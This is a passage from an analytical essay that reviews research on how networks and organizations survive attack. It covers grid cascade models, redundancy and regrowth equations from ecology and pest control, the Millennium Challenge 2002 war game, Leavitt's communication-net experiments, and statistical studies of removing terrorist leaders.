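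They simulated the Polish grid, with 2,383 nodes, and gave it a communication network of nearly the same shape. After removing 5% of the grid's nodes at random, they recorded how often the grid could still meet at least half of the original demand. They repeated this with different shares of the nodes connected to the communication network, under three assumptions:

| Version | How failures pass between the networks | Effect of more coupling |
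|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Communication nodes never lose power | Lower risk |
| Intermediate | A communication node may fail, with a probability equal to the share of local demand that has lost power | Lower risk |
| Vulnerable | As in the intermediate version, but generators and loads also shut down when their communication node fails | Higher risk |

When Korkali and colleagues ran a version of the original model on the same grid, more coupling always increased the risk. Whether coupling raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on whether the links help more than they spread damage. They consider the vulnerable version unrealistic because engineers design grids to avoid that kind of dependence.

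Their simulations involve random failures, though they acknowledge in their introduction that automation can let cyberattacks reach more critical components. Coupling lowers the risk in these simulations because a control center works to contain the damage. An attacker who disabled the center would remove that benefit, and one who took control of it could use the same links to do harm. The finding is therefore more reassuring about storms and equipment faults than about attacks by a capable adversary.

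*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) used a more abstract model, in which a moderate number of connections between two networks made each network's largest cascades less likely but small cascades more common. Isolating the networks completely was the best way to avoid small cascades. In simulations by Korkali and colleagues, by contrast, the best choice was always either full coupling or none.

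### From possible collapse to real systems

The models and experiments show that a system with no center and no hubs can collapse suddenly after a random loss that each of its parts could have survived alone. Having many alternative routes within one network is therefore not enough to show that it would survive an attack. Valdez and colleagues add that a coupled system near its threshold can look stable until a very small further loss brings it down, so the fact that a system survived earlier losses is limited evidence that it is safe.

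The models cannot show how close any real system is to such a threshold. The figure of 39% applies to random networks with four links per node in which every node has exactly one partner, fails as soon as that partner does, and cannot function outside the giant component. A hospital with its own generator and well meets none of these conditions. Valdez and colleagues, who include Buldyrev and Havlin, write that physics models of this kind demonstrate possible behaviors but do not give the precise predictions engineers would need for a particular system.

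Real networks also depend on one another for repairs, since crews need passable roads, fuel and working telephones. This dependence is much better documented than the back-and-forth cascades the model describes, for which *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (2020) notes there is little direct evidence in real networks. The paper cites at least 85 reported incidents of repair dependence after Hurricane Sandy struck the US East Coast in 2012. Its own data on millions of US power failures show that recovery times rise nonlinearly after large disturbances. Repair dependence may not enlarge the initial damage, but it prolongs the outage and gives an attacker more time to strike again before repairs are finished.

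## Models of spare parts and regrowth under continuing attack

How well a target withstands continuing attack depends on whether it relies on redundancy (the spare parts it already has) or regenerative capacity (its ability to make new ones). A few short equations show how each fares against a total attacker, who can strike every node at once.

### Spare copies

Suppose an organization keeps n copies of something it needs, such as a set of records, and one copy is enough. If an attack destroys each copy with probability q, independently of the others, it destroys all of them with probability q to the power n. With q = 0.5, ten copies all fail in about one attack in a thousand. But the protection disappears as q approaches one:

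| Chance of losing each copy | Chance of losing all ten | Copies needed to keep the chance of total loss below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 90% | 35% | 44 |
| 99% | 90% | 459 |
| 100% | 100% | No number is enough |

Repeating the attack has the same effect as raising q. A copy with a 50% chance of surviving one attack has only a 3% chance of surviving five. If nobody replaces the losses, the chance that all ten copies are gone is 73% after five attacks and 99% after ten.

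The formula also holds only if losses are independent, but ten copies in one building can all burn in the same fire. If a single cause destroys every copy with probability s, the chance of total loss is s + (1 − s)qⁿ, which never falls below s. With s at 5%, a hundred copies are hardly safer than ten. Losses are especially unlikely to be independent when the attack is deliberate, because an attacker who has learned to destroy one copy can often use the same method on the rest.

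One remedy is *degeneracy*, the biologists' term for different parts that can do the same job. Radios and runners can both carry orders, but jamming stops only the radios. Suppose that, for any given design, there is a 20% chance that the attacker knows a flaw they can use to destroy every copy, and that each copy otherwise has a 50% chance of surviving. With ten copies of one design, all ten fail about 20% of the time. With five copies each of two designs whose flaws are unrelated, all ten fail about 5% of the time. The risk is higher if the designs share a weakness, such as needing the same electricity supply. Degeneracy also makes it less likely that an attacker will have a method for every design, but it does not stop one who does.

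### Regrowth against removal

For a target that replaces its losses, let x be the share of nodes alive, r the regrowth rate and h the removal rate:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x) − hx

Survivors produce replacements at rate r when most places are empty, and more slowly as the places fill up, hence the factor 1 − x. The attacker removes survivors at rate h. The two balance when r(1 − x) = h, so the surviving share is

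x = 1 − h/r

This is above zero only if h is less than r. If removal is at least as fast as regrowth, the target dies out however large it was at the start.

With r = 0.5 a year, a removal rate of 0.4 leaves 20% of the nodes alive and a rate of 0.6 leaves none. It takes a long time for the difference to become obvious:

| Years of attack | Alive with h = 0.4 | Alive with h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 43% |
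| 10 | 28% | 9% |
| 30 | 21% | 1% |
| Long run | 20% | 0% |

After two years both campaigns look like successes, but the weaker one will never finish the job.

A single blow is much less effective. With no further attack, recovery from 10% to 90% takes ln(81)/r, or about 8.8 years. If the blow leaves 1% alive instead of 10%, recovery takes about 13.6 years, only about five years longer. While survivors are few, they need about 4.6 years to multiply tenfold. Repeated blows that each destroy 90% of the nodes will therefore eliminate the target if they come less than 4.6 years apart, but not if they come further apart.

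Regrowth needs surviving nodes, so an attacker who destroys every node in the first strike defeats regeneration as completely as it defeats redundancy. The equation also treats x as continuous, but the last three or four real nodes may be lost by chance even when r is larger than h.

### Levins's patches

The equation has the same form as one that the ecologist Richard Levins published in 1969. *A strategy to what end?* (Hasnes-Beninson 2024) traces that paper to Levins's interest in controlling farm pests without pesticides, so he was already looking at the problem from the attacker's point of view. Levins imagined a species in many separate patches of habitat. Its population in any one patch may die out, but migrants from other patches can settle there again. In his version, x is the share of patches occupied, r the rate of colonization and h the rate of local extinction.

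*The model by Levins (1969)* describes the main simplification, that migrants enter a common pool and are equally likely to land in any patch. It also shows that the species approaches its long-run level at a speed equal to the difference between the two rates. In the example above, that difference is only 0.1 a year for both campaigns, so their results take decades to appear. Levins also ignored how many individuals live in each patch. *How Levins' dynamics emerges from a Ricker metapopulation model on the brink* (Elías-Wolff, Eriksson and colleagues, 2013) derives his dynamics from a more detailed model of a species close to extinction, the case that matters most here.

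Hubs can change the result. *Extinction thresholds* (Bascompte 2003) reviews work by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani on computer viruses, which survived even when many computers had the right antivirus software. In their model, a virus on a random network dies out if it spreads more slowly than some threshold rate. On a scale-free network the threshold vanishes, because the hubs keep reinfecting the other computers. For habitat patches, Bascompte allows that the threshold may only shrink rather than vanish. The remedy is to treat the hubs first, so an informed attacker again does far better than one who strikes at random.

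Correlated losses weaken regrowth as well as redundancy. In another model that Bascompte describes, the young from all patches mix each year and spread out evenly again. Suppose each patch has an even chance of a good year, in which its population triples, or a bad one, in which it loses 80%. The population of a single patch grows by a factor of 1.6 in the average year but still dies out, because a good year and a bad year multiply it by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. With two patches, the population grows by about 11% a year in the long run if their good and bad years are independent, but dies out if those years always coincide.

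Real attackers also seldom reach the whole population. In *Modeling ecological traps for the control of feral pigs*, killing pigs in too small a part of an area achieves little, because others move in. But for species that breed fairly slowly, a high enough removal rate can draw in and kill animals from outside the controlled area, which lowers numbers outside it too. Untouched territory therefore helps a population recover only if it produces newcomers faster than the attacker can kill them.

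### When there are too few to regrow

In Levins's model, survivors multiply fastest when they are rare. In many species, however, growth slows as density falls below a certain level, for example because animals fail to find mates or become inbred. Ecologists call this the *Allee effect*. If it is strong enough, a population below some minimum size dies out even without further attack.

Bascompte and Liebhold used the number of males caught in traps to estimate this minimum for the gypsy moth, a forest pest in North America, at about 107 males per colony. Because conditions vary from year to year, a colony slightly below the minimum may still recover. In their simulations, a treatment that killed at least 80% of the moths was likely to eradicate a colony with fewer than 100 trapped males.

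*Allee Effects in Metapopulation Dynamics* (Amarasekare, 1998) added such a minimum to Levins's model, so regrowth faster than removal no longer guarantees survival. If regrowth fails below 15%, then after the campaign that leaves 20% alive, one extra blow that removes a little over a quarter of the survivors is enough to make the rest die out, even though r is still larger than h. Amarasekare's evidence from nature is suggestive but indirect. Several butterfly species, for instance, occupy either nearly all the patches in a region or none, as one would expect if intermediate levels were unstable.

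Human organizations may have similar minimums. A clandestine group needs enough members to raise money, train recruits and hide people, so it might collapse even if some members are still free. The moth data cannot show how large that minimum is for any particular group.

### Finding the last survivors

A constant h means that the attacker finds the same share of survivors each year, however few are left. If that takes the same effort every year, each kill takes ten times as much effort when the population falls to a tenth. In practice the share is likely to fall, because the attacker removes the easiest targets first and the rest learn to hide.

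Suppose the removal rate is 0.6x/(x + 0.05), which is about 0.57 at the start and 0.3 when 5% are left. With r = 0.5, about 13% survive indefinitely. With a constant rate of 0.6, none would. If the removal rate falls toward zero as the number of survivors does, the survivors regrow unless the attacker spends increasing effort on fewer targets or an Allee effect stops them. With an Allee effect, the outcome depends on whether survivors become too scattered to rebuild before they become too scattered to find.

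### Attacks on what regrowth needs

An attacker can also reduce the regrowth rate, r, without increasing the killing. In the first campaign, lowering r from 0.5 to 0.35 a year would lead to extinction instead of 20% survival.

Destroying the places where new nodes could grow has a similar effect. If a share D of patches is permanently unusable, Bascompte gives the surviving share as 1 − D − h/r. With r = 0.5 and h = 0.4, destroying 20% of the patches eliminates the species even though 80% remain intact, because migrants that land in ruined patches are lost and the species had only a small surplus of migrants. The share of patches that must be destroyed to eliminate the species equals the share occupied beforehand, so an observer can estimate it without knowing either rate. If migrants reach only neighboring patches, less destruction is needed than this rule implies. The same mathematics explains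 why vaccination can eliminate a disease without reaching everyone, since vaccinated people correspond to ruined patches.

Pest controllers attack regrowth when they release sterile insects, which mate with wild ones and leave no offspring. *Sterile Insect Technique in a n-patch System with Allee Effect* (Bliman, de la Tousche and Dumont, 2026) models the chance of a successful mating as x/(x + a), where x here is the number of wild adults. Releasing sterile insects in effect raises a, which makes successful mating less likely. If a is 100, the chance is 50% for a population of 100 but only 9% for a population of 10. The method therefore works better as the population shrinks, whereas hunting works worse. If mating is already hard enough at low numbers without the sterile insects, the releases can stop before the last wild insect is gone.

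Combining methods can backfire, though. Traps kill sterile insects as well as wild ones. In simulations by Bliman and colleagues, adding traps raised the number of sterile insects that had to be released each day to eliminate the pest. But when releases were already large enough to eliminate it, adding traps shortened the campaign.

### Networks that repair themselves

The regrowth equation leaves out who is linked to whom. Majdandzic and colleagues add recovery to a network model, which Valdez and colleagues summarize. A node fails on its own or because too few of its neighbors are working, and failed nodes recover after some time. The share of working nodes shows *hysteresis*, meaning it depends on the network's history as well as present conditions. A network of limited size can switch back and forth between having most nodes working and having most nodes failed.

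A simplified equation from *Impact of embedding on predictability of failure-recovery dynamics in networks* (2016) shows why there are two states. If a is the share of failed nodes and no node fails by itself, a changes at the rate ra²(1 − a) − a. Here r is the rate at which failed neighbors bring down a working node, and the last term is recovery. With r = 4.5, a network that loses less than a third of its nodes recovers completely, while one that loses more settles with two-thirds of them down. It can then recover only if r drops below 4 or if someone repairs enough nodes at once to bring the failed share under a third. Scattered repairs may not last, because in the model from *Persistent Threshold Dynamics with Recovery in Complex Networks* (2019), a repaired node fails again immediately if too few of its neighbors work.

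In *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, Danziger and Barabási model two networks that need each other for repairs, such as a power grid and a road network. Damage in one slows repairs in the other but does not spread to it. In one example, two random networks have four links per node, and nodes with intact support are repaired ten times as fast as they are damaged. Without the coupling, about 91% of nodes work in the long run, and the networks return to that level after any loss. With full coupling, about 90% work, so the dependence is hard to notice in normal times. But if both networks lose about three-quarters of their nodes, neither can supply the other's repairs, and neither recovers.

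Danziger and Barabási call this a "catch 22" and conclude that restarting a collapsed system is harder than keeping a damaged one running. Their data on power cuts during a 2019 storm in Texas, where repairs were slow only near flooded roads, support the mechanism but not the model's prediction of permanent collapse. In the model, an attacker only has to outpace repair until the two networks can no longer restart each other.

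## War games and group experiments on attacked command structures

The nodes in these models follow fixed rules, whereas people under attack can find new ways to pass on orders and can also misunderstand the orders they receive. War games and laboratory experiments show some of this, because the organizers decide who may talk to whom and observe how real people respond. In the most famous example, Millennium Challenge 2002, the American side was testing methods for paralyzing an enemy, and a weaker opponent destroyed much of its simulated fleet within minutes.

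### The design of Millennium Challenge

The Millennium Challenge war game took place in July and August 2002 and involved over 13,500 service members at 25 locations, with a mix of real and simulated forces. According to U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, it was meant to assess "rapid decisive operations". These relied on effects-based operations, which Mattis later told the same command to abandon, and on the operational net assessment, a database about the enemy. General Buck Kernan, then head of the command, said at a press briefing that the database treated the adversary as "a system of systems" (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*, 2002).

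*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the fullest account of the game from both sides. The American side, Blue, had 350 players under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Red had 90 players under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, who played a rogue commander in the south of a Gulf country. The scenario was set in 2007. Red could use only weapons it might plausibly have by then, but Blue had some that the Pentagon did not expect to field until well afterwards. Controllers judged the results and could intervene.

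Van Riper already distrusted the command's games. In a game the year before, controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his deeply buried missiles, although the Blue commander never knew where they were. The controllers assumed that future sensors would find them. A game run on that assumption cannot test whether an attacker can find its targets, which is often the hardest part of paralyzing an adversary.

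### How Red kept command working

In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) described how he ran his forces. The Pentagon released part of this report in 2024, eleven years after Nate Jones, then at the National Security Archive, requested it (National Security Archive, 2024).

Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept electronic communications. He discouraged the use of cell phones and satellite links for anything but routine traffic, and even that was in code. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages, and control towers signaled to aircraft with lights. He gave mission-type orders, as the German army had in the First World War, and relied on officers who had known each other long enough to need little explanation. He wanted to command his forces without directly controlling their operations.

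Red was therefore still a hierarchy under one general, but its decisions were decentralized. The terrorists and pirates in the scenario were more loosely connected. Van Riper gave them their own aims so that destroying his army would not directly disable them.

Controllers who modeled the damage to Red's communications expected that once Blue destroyed certain nodes, Red would switch to phones and satellites that Blue could intercept. They did not foresee how Red would actually adapt. According to Van Riper, they changed their minds only after detailed briefings, even though Blue's own database described his methods.

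Commanding Red's forces was probably easier in the game than it would have been in a war. Van Riper followed events through briefings with screenshots from his units' workstations, and he could visit his air, land and sea commanders in their rooms. Blue could destroy Red's simulated communications without preventing these visits, so the game is weak evidence about the delays and misunderstandings that couriers would cause under real bombing.

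### The first strike

Blue sent Red an ultimatum that expired on July 27. Van Riper assumed the Americans would attack at the deadline and decided to strike first. Missiles from land, ships and aircraft, together with speedboats full of explosives, overwhelmed the fleet's defenses. Zenko puts the losses at 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, and quotes Van Riper as saying that the attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

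Blue had received warnings but did not act on them in time. The day before the deadline, Red flew a rehearsal with about two-thirds of the aircraft it planned to use, and Van Riper noticed no reaction. An assessment from mid-July had concluded that Red was training to hit a valuable American target with many weapons at nearly the same moment.

The strike is often remembered as a victory of low technology over high technology. It was also a successful parallel attack of the kind Warden recommends, carried out by the side Blue had hoped to paralyze. The strike does not show that Red's command could survive such an attack, because Red struck before Blue's offensive began.

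Kernan argued that flaws in the simulation had exposed the fleet. The real ships in the exercise had to keep to approved training lanes near the coast, and the simulation copied their positions, so the fleet was visible from shore when it would normally have stayed over the horizon. The controllers also had to turn off some of the simulated ships' self-defense systems because the systems had started attacking commercial traffic.

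According to Van Riper's report, a retired Navy officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare assessed the damage. After learning that the software had kept Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, he removed every hit by those missiles, which lowered the count of ships lost by one. But the correction did not account for the fleet's position near the coast or its other missing defenses, so the count is still unreliable. The evidence that Red surprised Blue is stronger, because the command's own final report, as Zenko summarizes it, acknowledged the surprise and attributed it largely to Blue keeping to well-known American tactics.

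### A decapitation by script

The controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that they based the number on what Blue needed to continue. Kernan told Zenko that he had little choice, because real troops waiting to practice a landing were available for only 36 hours.

From July 29 the exercise director sent instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to expose its air defenses so that Blue could destroy them, and it was not allowed to fire at the transport aircraft. Van Riper stepped down as commander six days into the game and stayed on as an adviser.

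Blue also tried to kill the general he had been playing. On August 1 Red's staff began entering the general's location in the simulation, but Blue's surveillance could not find him. From August 5 the controllers scripted the general's location each day, until he died on August 9 in a special operations raid they had planned. When Blue could not gather enough troops to attack four defended islands, the controllers had Red's forces on two of them surrender.

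The raid is not evidence that decapitation works, because the controllers led Blue to its target. Van Riper points out that Red still held the southern mainland at the end, but the controllers were also scripting Red's side, so this is not evidence that Red could do without its general. The search between August 1 and August 5 is more informative, because Blue could not find one man even with better sensors than the Pentagon then had.

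Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the result. In his view, Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. An exercise tests how well forces perform against an opponent, whereas this experiment was meant to examine new concepts, and the organizers had limited time to create the right conditions. In one raid, Kernan was more interested in whether the commander could gather intelligence and plan quickly than in whether the commander won.

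That is a sensible way to test planning software. But Kernan had promised "free play" before the game and said that Red could win, and Zenko quotes a line from the final report, "the end state was scripted". Because the ending was fixed, the game could test whether a staff can plan a raid quickly but not whether the raid would disable the enemy. Kernan still thought effects-based operations were a sound concept, but he did not consider them ready for approval.

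It is also doubtful that Blue attempted paralysis. Van Riper saw widespread destruction of airfields, ports, transport, communications and troops, but no sign that Blue was choosing key links and nodes. Millennium Challenge is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument. Its most useful lesson is that a hierarchy can prepare for the loss of its communications by training subordinates to act without them.

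### Circles and wheels

Laboratory experiments offer much better control over who can communicate with whom. Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, tested ideas that Alex Bavelas had developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and published the results as an article in 1951. He divided 100 undergraduates into 20 groups of five and seated each group around a table with partitions. They could communicate only by pushing written cards through slots, and he blocked some of the slots to create four layouts:

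- In the *circle*, each member could write to two neighbors.
- In the *chain*, the members formed a line, so the two at the ends had only one neighbor each.
- In the *Y*, one member had links to three others, one of whom passed messages to and from the fifth.
- In the *wheel*, one member at the center had links to all the others, who had no links to each other.

Each member received a card with five of six possible symbols. Only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and a trial ended when every member had indicated which one they thought it was. Each group completed 15 trials.

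Any of the layouts allows a solution in eight messages, four to bring the information to one person and four to send out the answer. If everyone sends one message at a time and all messages take equally long, the wheel needs five steps, because the center has to write to the others one after another. The circle can finish in three steps if its members exchange information simultaneously, though this takes 14 messages. On paper, then, the circle is the faster layout. The students' results were different:

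| Average per group | Circle | Chain | Y | Wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest correct trial, in seconds | 50.4 | 53.2 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| Fewest messages in a correct trial | 19.6 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Errors in all 15 trials | 16.6 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Errors in the last eight trials | 7.6 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Members' enjoyment of their job, from 0 to 100 | 65.6 | 62.3 | 58.4 | 46.7 |

The wheel groups usually settled on sending everything to the center by the fourth or fifth trial. The circle groups never found a consistent method, and their members mostly kept sending messages until someone had the answer. Many of them said afterwards that their group needed a plan, yet the five circle groups together sent only 15 messages about how to organize, compared with 42 to 45 in each of the other layouts. Having a center was a clear advantage for this simple task because the circle groups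 had enough links, but nobody's position made them the obvious person to collect the information.

The difference in speed is less certain than the difference in messages. Times varied so much between groups that Leavitt did not think he had properly tested speed, and the gap between the circle and the wheel was statistically significant only in the fastest trials.

### What happens when the center is wrong

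One group made 34 of the 49 errors in the wheel layout. Some members had begun to save time by sending only the symbol missing from their card. The man at the center mistook these symbols for answers and passed them on to everyone else. The group corrected the problem after a few trials. An attacker who could mislead the center for longer might do more harm than one who removed it, because the other members would keep following its instructions.

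Circle members pointed out wrong answers more often, in an average of 4.8 messages per group, compared with one or fewer in the other layouts. Leavitt also writes that the circle corrected a larger share of its errors than any other layout, at 61%. But his averages show that the wheel corrected more, about 78% over all 15 trials, although the one confused group made most of the wheel's errors. The circle did correct a larger share than the chain and the Y, which corrected less than 40%.

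The time-saving trick is also weak evidence of how the groups adapted. It appeared in only two of the five circle groups, but all the members of both were using it by the end. All five chain groups had at least one member who used it, but only one group adopted it completely. In at least one wheel group, a member who suggested the trick was told not to use it. Perhaps a good idea spreads more easily when nobody can reject it for the whole group, but with so few groups the difference could easily be chance.

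Leavitt did not remove anyone during the experiment, but some of the consequences are clear from his layouts. If the wheel lost its center, the remaining four people could not communicate, while a circle that lost any member would become a chain of four who could all still reach one another. Those four could not be sure of the answer unless the missing member had already shared the contents of the fifth card, because each card lacks a different symbol and four cards leave two candidates.

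This makes the circle's inefficiency look more useful. Its groups sent an average of 283 messages containing symbols, compared with 101 in the wheel. Many of these were unnecessary as long as everyone was present, but they also left copies of the information with more people. An organization that eliminates all such duplication may be more efficient, but it risks losing the information if it loses the one person who has all of it.

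*The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance*, a follow-up study, describes the setup as a prototype of situations in government and business, but stripped of the complexities of large-scale social life. The students worked together for about 50 minutes, had little to lose and could not open a blocked slot. Members of a real organization who lost their center would have strong reasons to find another way to reach each other, but they would have to do so while the attacker was looking for them.

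### Disrupting trust

An attacker may be able to disrupt a network without removing anyone if its members stop trusting each other. *Cooperation and distrust in extra-legal networks* notes that the authorities have mostly fought online criminal markets by arresting people and taking down the sites' infrastructure. It considers attacking users' reputations instead, through slander or "Sybil" operations, in which one attacker poses as many different users. Such tactics are hard to study in real markets, so the researchers ran a pilot to see whether a laboratory experiment was feasible.

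An attack on trust leaves every node and channel in place, so a map of the network would show no damage. Spare channels would not help much, since members would doubt the messages that arrived through them. Van Riper's system could be especially vulnerable, because it needed few messages only because his officers trusted and understood one another, and its couriers would be useless if nobody believed them.

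## Statistical studies of killing or capturing leaders

The controllers of Millennium Challenge scripted the death of Red's general, so nobody learned whether his forces could have fought on without him. Real attacks on leaders provide better evidence. Since 1970, governments have killed or captured the leaders of more than a hundred terrorist groups, and political scientists have compared the results statistically. They have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they measure different outcomes. A group that loses its leader may collapse (stop operating), fragment into smaller groups, or stay in one piece but carry out fewer attacks.

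The political scientist Jenna Jordan is the leading skeptic of killing or capturing leaders. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*, she concluded in a 2009 article that removing leaders is not an effective way to fight terrorist groups and often helps the groups survive longer. She revisited the question with far more data in her 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*.

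Two articles in *International Security* challenged her in 2012. In *Targeting Top Terrorists*, Price (2012) found that terrorist groups are much more likely to end if they lose a leader. Patrick Johnston reached a similar conclusion about insurgencies and summarized it in a policy brief, *The Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Combating Insurgencies*. His method, which he had explained in an earlier draft, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Counterinsurgency Campaigns* (2010), resembles that of Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, who compared successful with failed assassinations of national leaders in *Hit or Miss?* (2009). *Organizational Structure and the Effects of Targeting Terrorist Leadership* (Rowlands and Kilberg, 2011) examined whether the effect depends on how a group is organized.

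| Study | Cases | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Olken | Assassination attempts on national leaders | Successful and failed attempts | Start and end of wars | Effects in both directions |
| Jordan's 2009 article | 298 incidents, 96 groups, 1945–2004 | Groups that lost no leader | Two years without activity | Success in 17% of incidents |
| Price | 204 removals, 207 groups, 1970–2008 | Groups that lost no leader | End of the group | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
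| Johnston | 118 attempts, 46 of them successful, in 90 insurgencies, 1975–2003 | Successful and failed attempts | End of the war, government victory, violence | War more likely to end, government more likely to win |
| Rowlands and Kilberg | 249 groups with at least ten attacks, 1970–2007 | Groups with no recent loss | End of the group, number of attacks | No clear effect on endings, about 38% fewer attacks |
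| Jordan's 2019 book | 1,276 incidents, 180 groups, 1970–2016 | Groups that lost no leader | Activity, attacks, survival | Mostly ineffective, especially against large and Islamist groups |

### Hits and near misses

Johnston notes that governments often attack leaders when a war has reached a stalemate or the enemy has become especially dangerous. If the enemy then keeps fighting well, the tactic may look useless only because the government was already in trouble. Conversely, an army that is overrunning a failing group may catch its leader along the way, and analysts may credit the capture with a collapse that was already happening.

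Comparing successful with failed attempts avoids much of this problem, because the difference between them is often luck. In 1916, agents of the American general John Pershing slipped poison into the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank more than half the cup and survived. During the first Chechen war, the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev escaped a Russian bomb because a change of schedule put him in a different car. In such cases the government had already decided to strike and nearly succeeded, so organizations whose leaders died in similar attacks were probably in much the same condition beforehand as those whose leaders survived. If the organizations that lost their leaders fare worse afterwards on average, that loss is the most likely reason.

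Johnston therefore left out rumored plots and raids on camps that the leader had abandoned well in advance. He then checked whether the successful and failed attempts differed in other ways. The governments involved had similar political systems and incomes in both groups, and the fighting took place at similar elevations and distances from the capital. Only population size differed noticeably, and that difference was no longer significant once he accounted for the region and the type of attempt.

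In Johnston's draft, an insurgency was about 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when the government removed the insurgents' leader than in a year when it tried and failed. The government was also about 32 points more likely to win. Deaths fell in most of his tests. The evidence that attacks became less frequent was weaker, and one version of the calculation showed a slight increase, although he lists fewer attacks among his main findings in the 2012 brief.

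A gap in outcomes between hits and misses could arise because hits help or because misses do harm, since a failed bombing may turn the public against the government. To separate these effects, Johnston compared years with attempts to similar years without any, and concluded that most of the gap came from the hits. He considers this result more speculative because he could match the years only on characteristics he had measured.

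Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, objects that judging the strategy requires a comparison with groups that never lost a leader. She adds that Johnston's data end in 2003 and cover only top leaders, whose loss may do the most damage. Her first objection matters to a government deciding whether to hunt leaders at all, because it must expect some attempts to fail, as 61% did in Johnston's data. Near misses are a better comparison for the narrower question of whether losing a leader damages an organization.

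Jones and Olken's results suggest that individual national leaders also matter. As Johnston summarizes them, a change of leader can make an intense war more likely to end, but can also make a new, low-intensity conflict more likely to break out. Neither outcome means that the state stopped functioning.

### Why Price and Jordan disagree

Price's and Jordan's results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In Price's data, 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader, or about 30%, ended within two years. Jordan's 17% success rate is based on incidents rather than groups, so a group that survives three losses and collapses after the fourth adds three failures and one success. Dividing Price's 40 endings by his 204 removals gives about 20%, close to Jordan's figure. Her test was also stricter. According to Rowlands and Kilberg, she counted a removal as a failure if the group carried out any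 attack in the next two years, even if it was falling apart.

Whether 30% is a lot depends on how many groups would have ended anyway. In Rowlands and Kilberg's data, a group had a 4.5% chance of ending in a given year, or about 9% over two years. Multiplying the yearly risk by 3.6, the low end of Price's range, raises the two-year figure to about 28%. The samples differ, so this is only a rough check, but losing a leader could plausibly triple a group's chance of collapse even though most groups survive the loss. Price emphasizes the increased risk, while Jordan emphasizes that most groups survive.

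Jordan's and Price's figures for groups that lost no leader are harder to reconcile. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Jordan found that 70% of these groups collapsed, a higher share than of groups whose leaders were attacked. In Price's data, about 71% of the groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008, compared with 50% to 58% of the others (his text and table give slightly different totals).

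Simple shares like these can mislead, because the longer a group lasts, the more chances it has to lose a leader. The groups that lost leaders will therefore include many long-lived ones, even if losing a leader shortens a group's life. Price's method reduces this problem by accounting for when each loss occurred. He also left out most groups with fewer than four attacks or no fatal attacks, many of which would have disappeared quickly whatever the government did.

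Jordan argues that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may be the cause. But Price also found a higher risk of groups ending when he counted only the year of the loss or the first two years. A better objection to those shorter tests is that governments may catch leaders whose groups are already collapsing. Price tried to rule this out by studying leaders who died of illness or in accidents. Their groups were 2.5 times as likely to end, but he had fewer than twenty such cases, none of those groups ended in the year of the death, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

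Price and Jordan agree that removing a leader does the most damage to young groups. Price estimates that it multiplies a group's risk of ending by 8.8 when the group is new and by 4.2 after ten years. He concludes that it may have no effect after about twenty years, as Jordan also found. His formula still gives a factor of 2.0 at that age, so he presumably means that the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

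Jordan and Price seem to contradict each other on religion. Jordan found religious groups the most resistant to losing a leader, while Price writes that religious groups that lose one are almost five times as likely to end as nationalist ones. But Price also reports that religious groups are otherwise about 77% less likely to end, and the two figures normally have to be multiplied in a model like his. Since 0.23 times 5 is about 1.15, religious and nationalist groups that have lost a leader would be roughly equally likely to end. His raw counts fit this reading better, as 17 of 36 such religious groups had ended by 2008, compared with 23 of 36 nationalist ones. Losing a leader seems to cancel the greater durability religious groups usually have, rather than make them especially fragile. Johnston found no difference between types of insurgency.

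The choice of cases may also matter. Jordan points out that Johnston's data did not require insurgent groups to have targeted civilians, and she is not surprised that different cases gave different results. In a roundtable on Jordan's book, which Tankel introduces in *No Silver Bullets*, Megan Stewart argues that the traits Jordan considers protective are typical of insurgent movements rather than of purely terrorist groups. If Stewart is right, insurgencies should be harder targets, which makes Johnston's positive results more surprising.

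### Does hierarchy make a group fragile?

In *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan attributes groups' resilience to bureaucracy, local support and an ideology that does not need the leader to interpret it. This is nearly the opposite of the usual objection to paralysis, according to which removing leaders should do the most harm to groups with a strong hierarchy. A bureaucracy makes it easier to reorganize after a loss, and supporters provide resources that help the group carry on. Hamas has all of these advantages. Miller (2023), in a review with the same title as Jordan's book, reports that Hamas's leadership survived 81 incidents of targeting.

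Price expects terrorist groups to be fragile because they are violent, secret and held together by values rather than pay, which makes their leaders influential and hard to replace. Leaders trying to avoid detection also have a reason not to set up formal procedures. Jordan replies that many groups set them up anyway, and that al-Qaeda in Iraq kept records despite the danger. Both arguments imply that a group needs a reliable way to replace its leader, and that secrecy can make this harder. Hiding may therefore make a group harder to attack but less able to recover from losing its leader.

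Price's results on other changes of leadership fit this idea. Killing or capturing a leader multiplied a group's risk of ending that year by 7.2, expelling the leader by 5.8, and a resignation by 4.7. The differences between these three figures were not statistically significant. Some leaders probably resign because their group is failing, so part of the effect may reflect a decline that had already begun. Still, if a group can suffer when its leader leaves voluntarily, at least part of the harm comes from the difficulty of replacing the leader.

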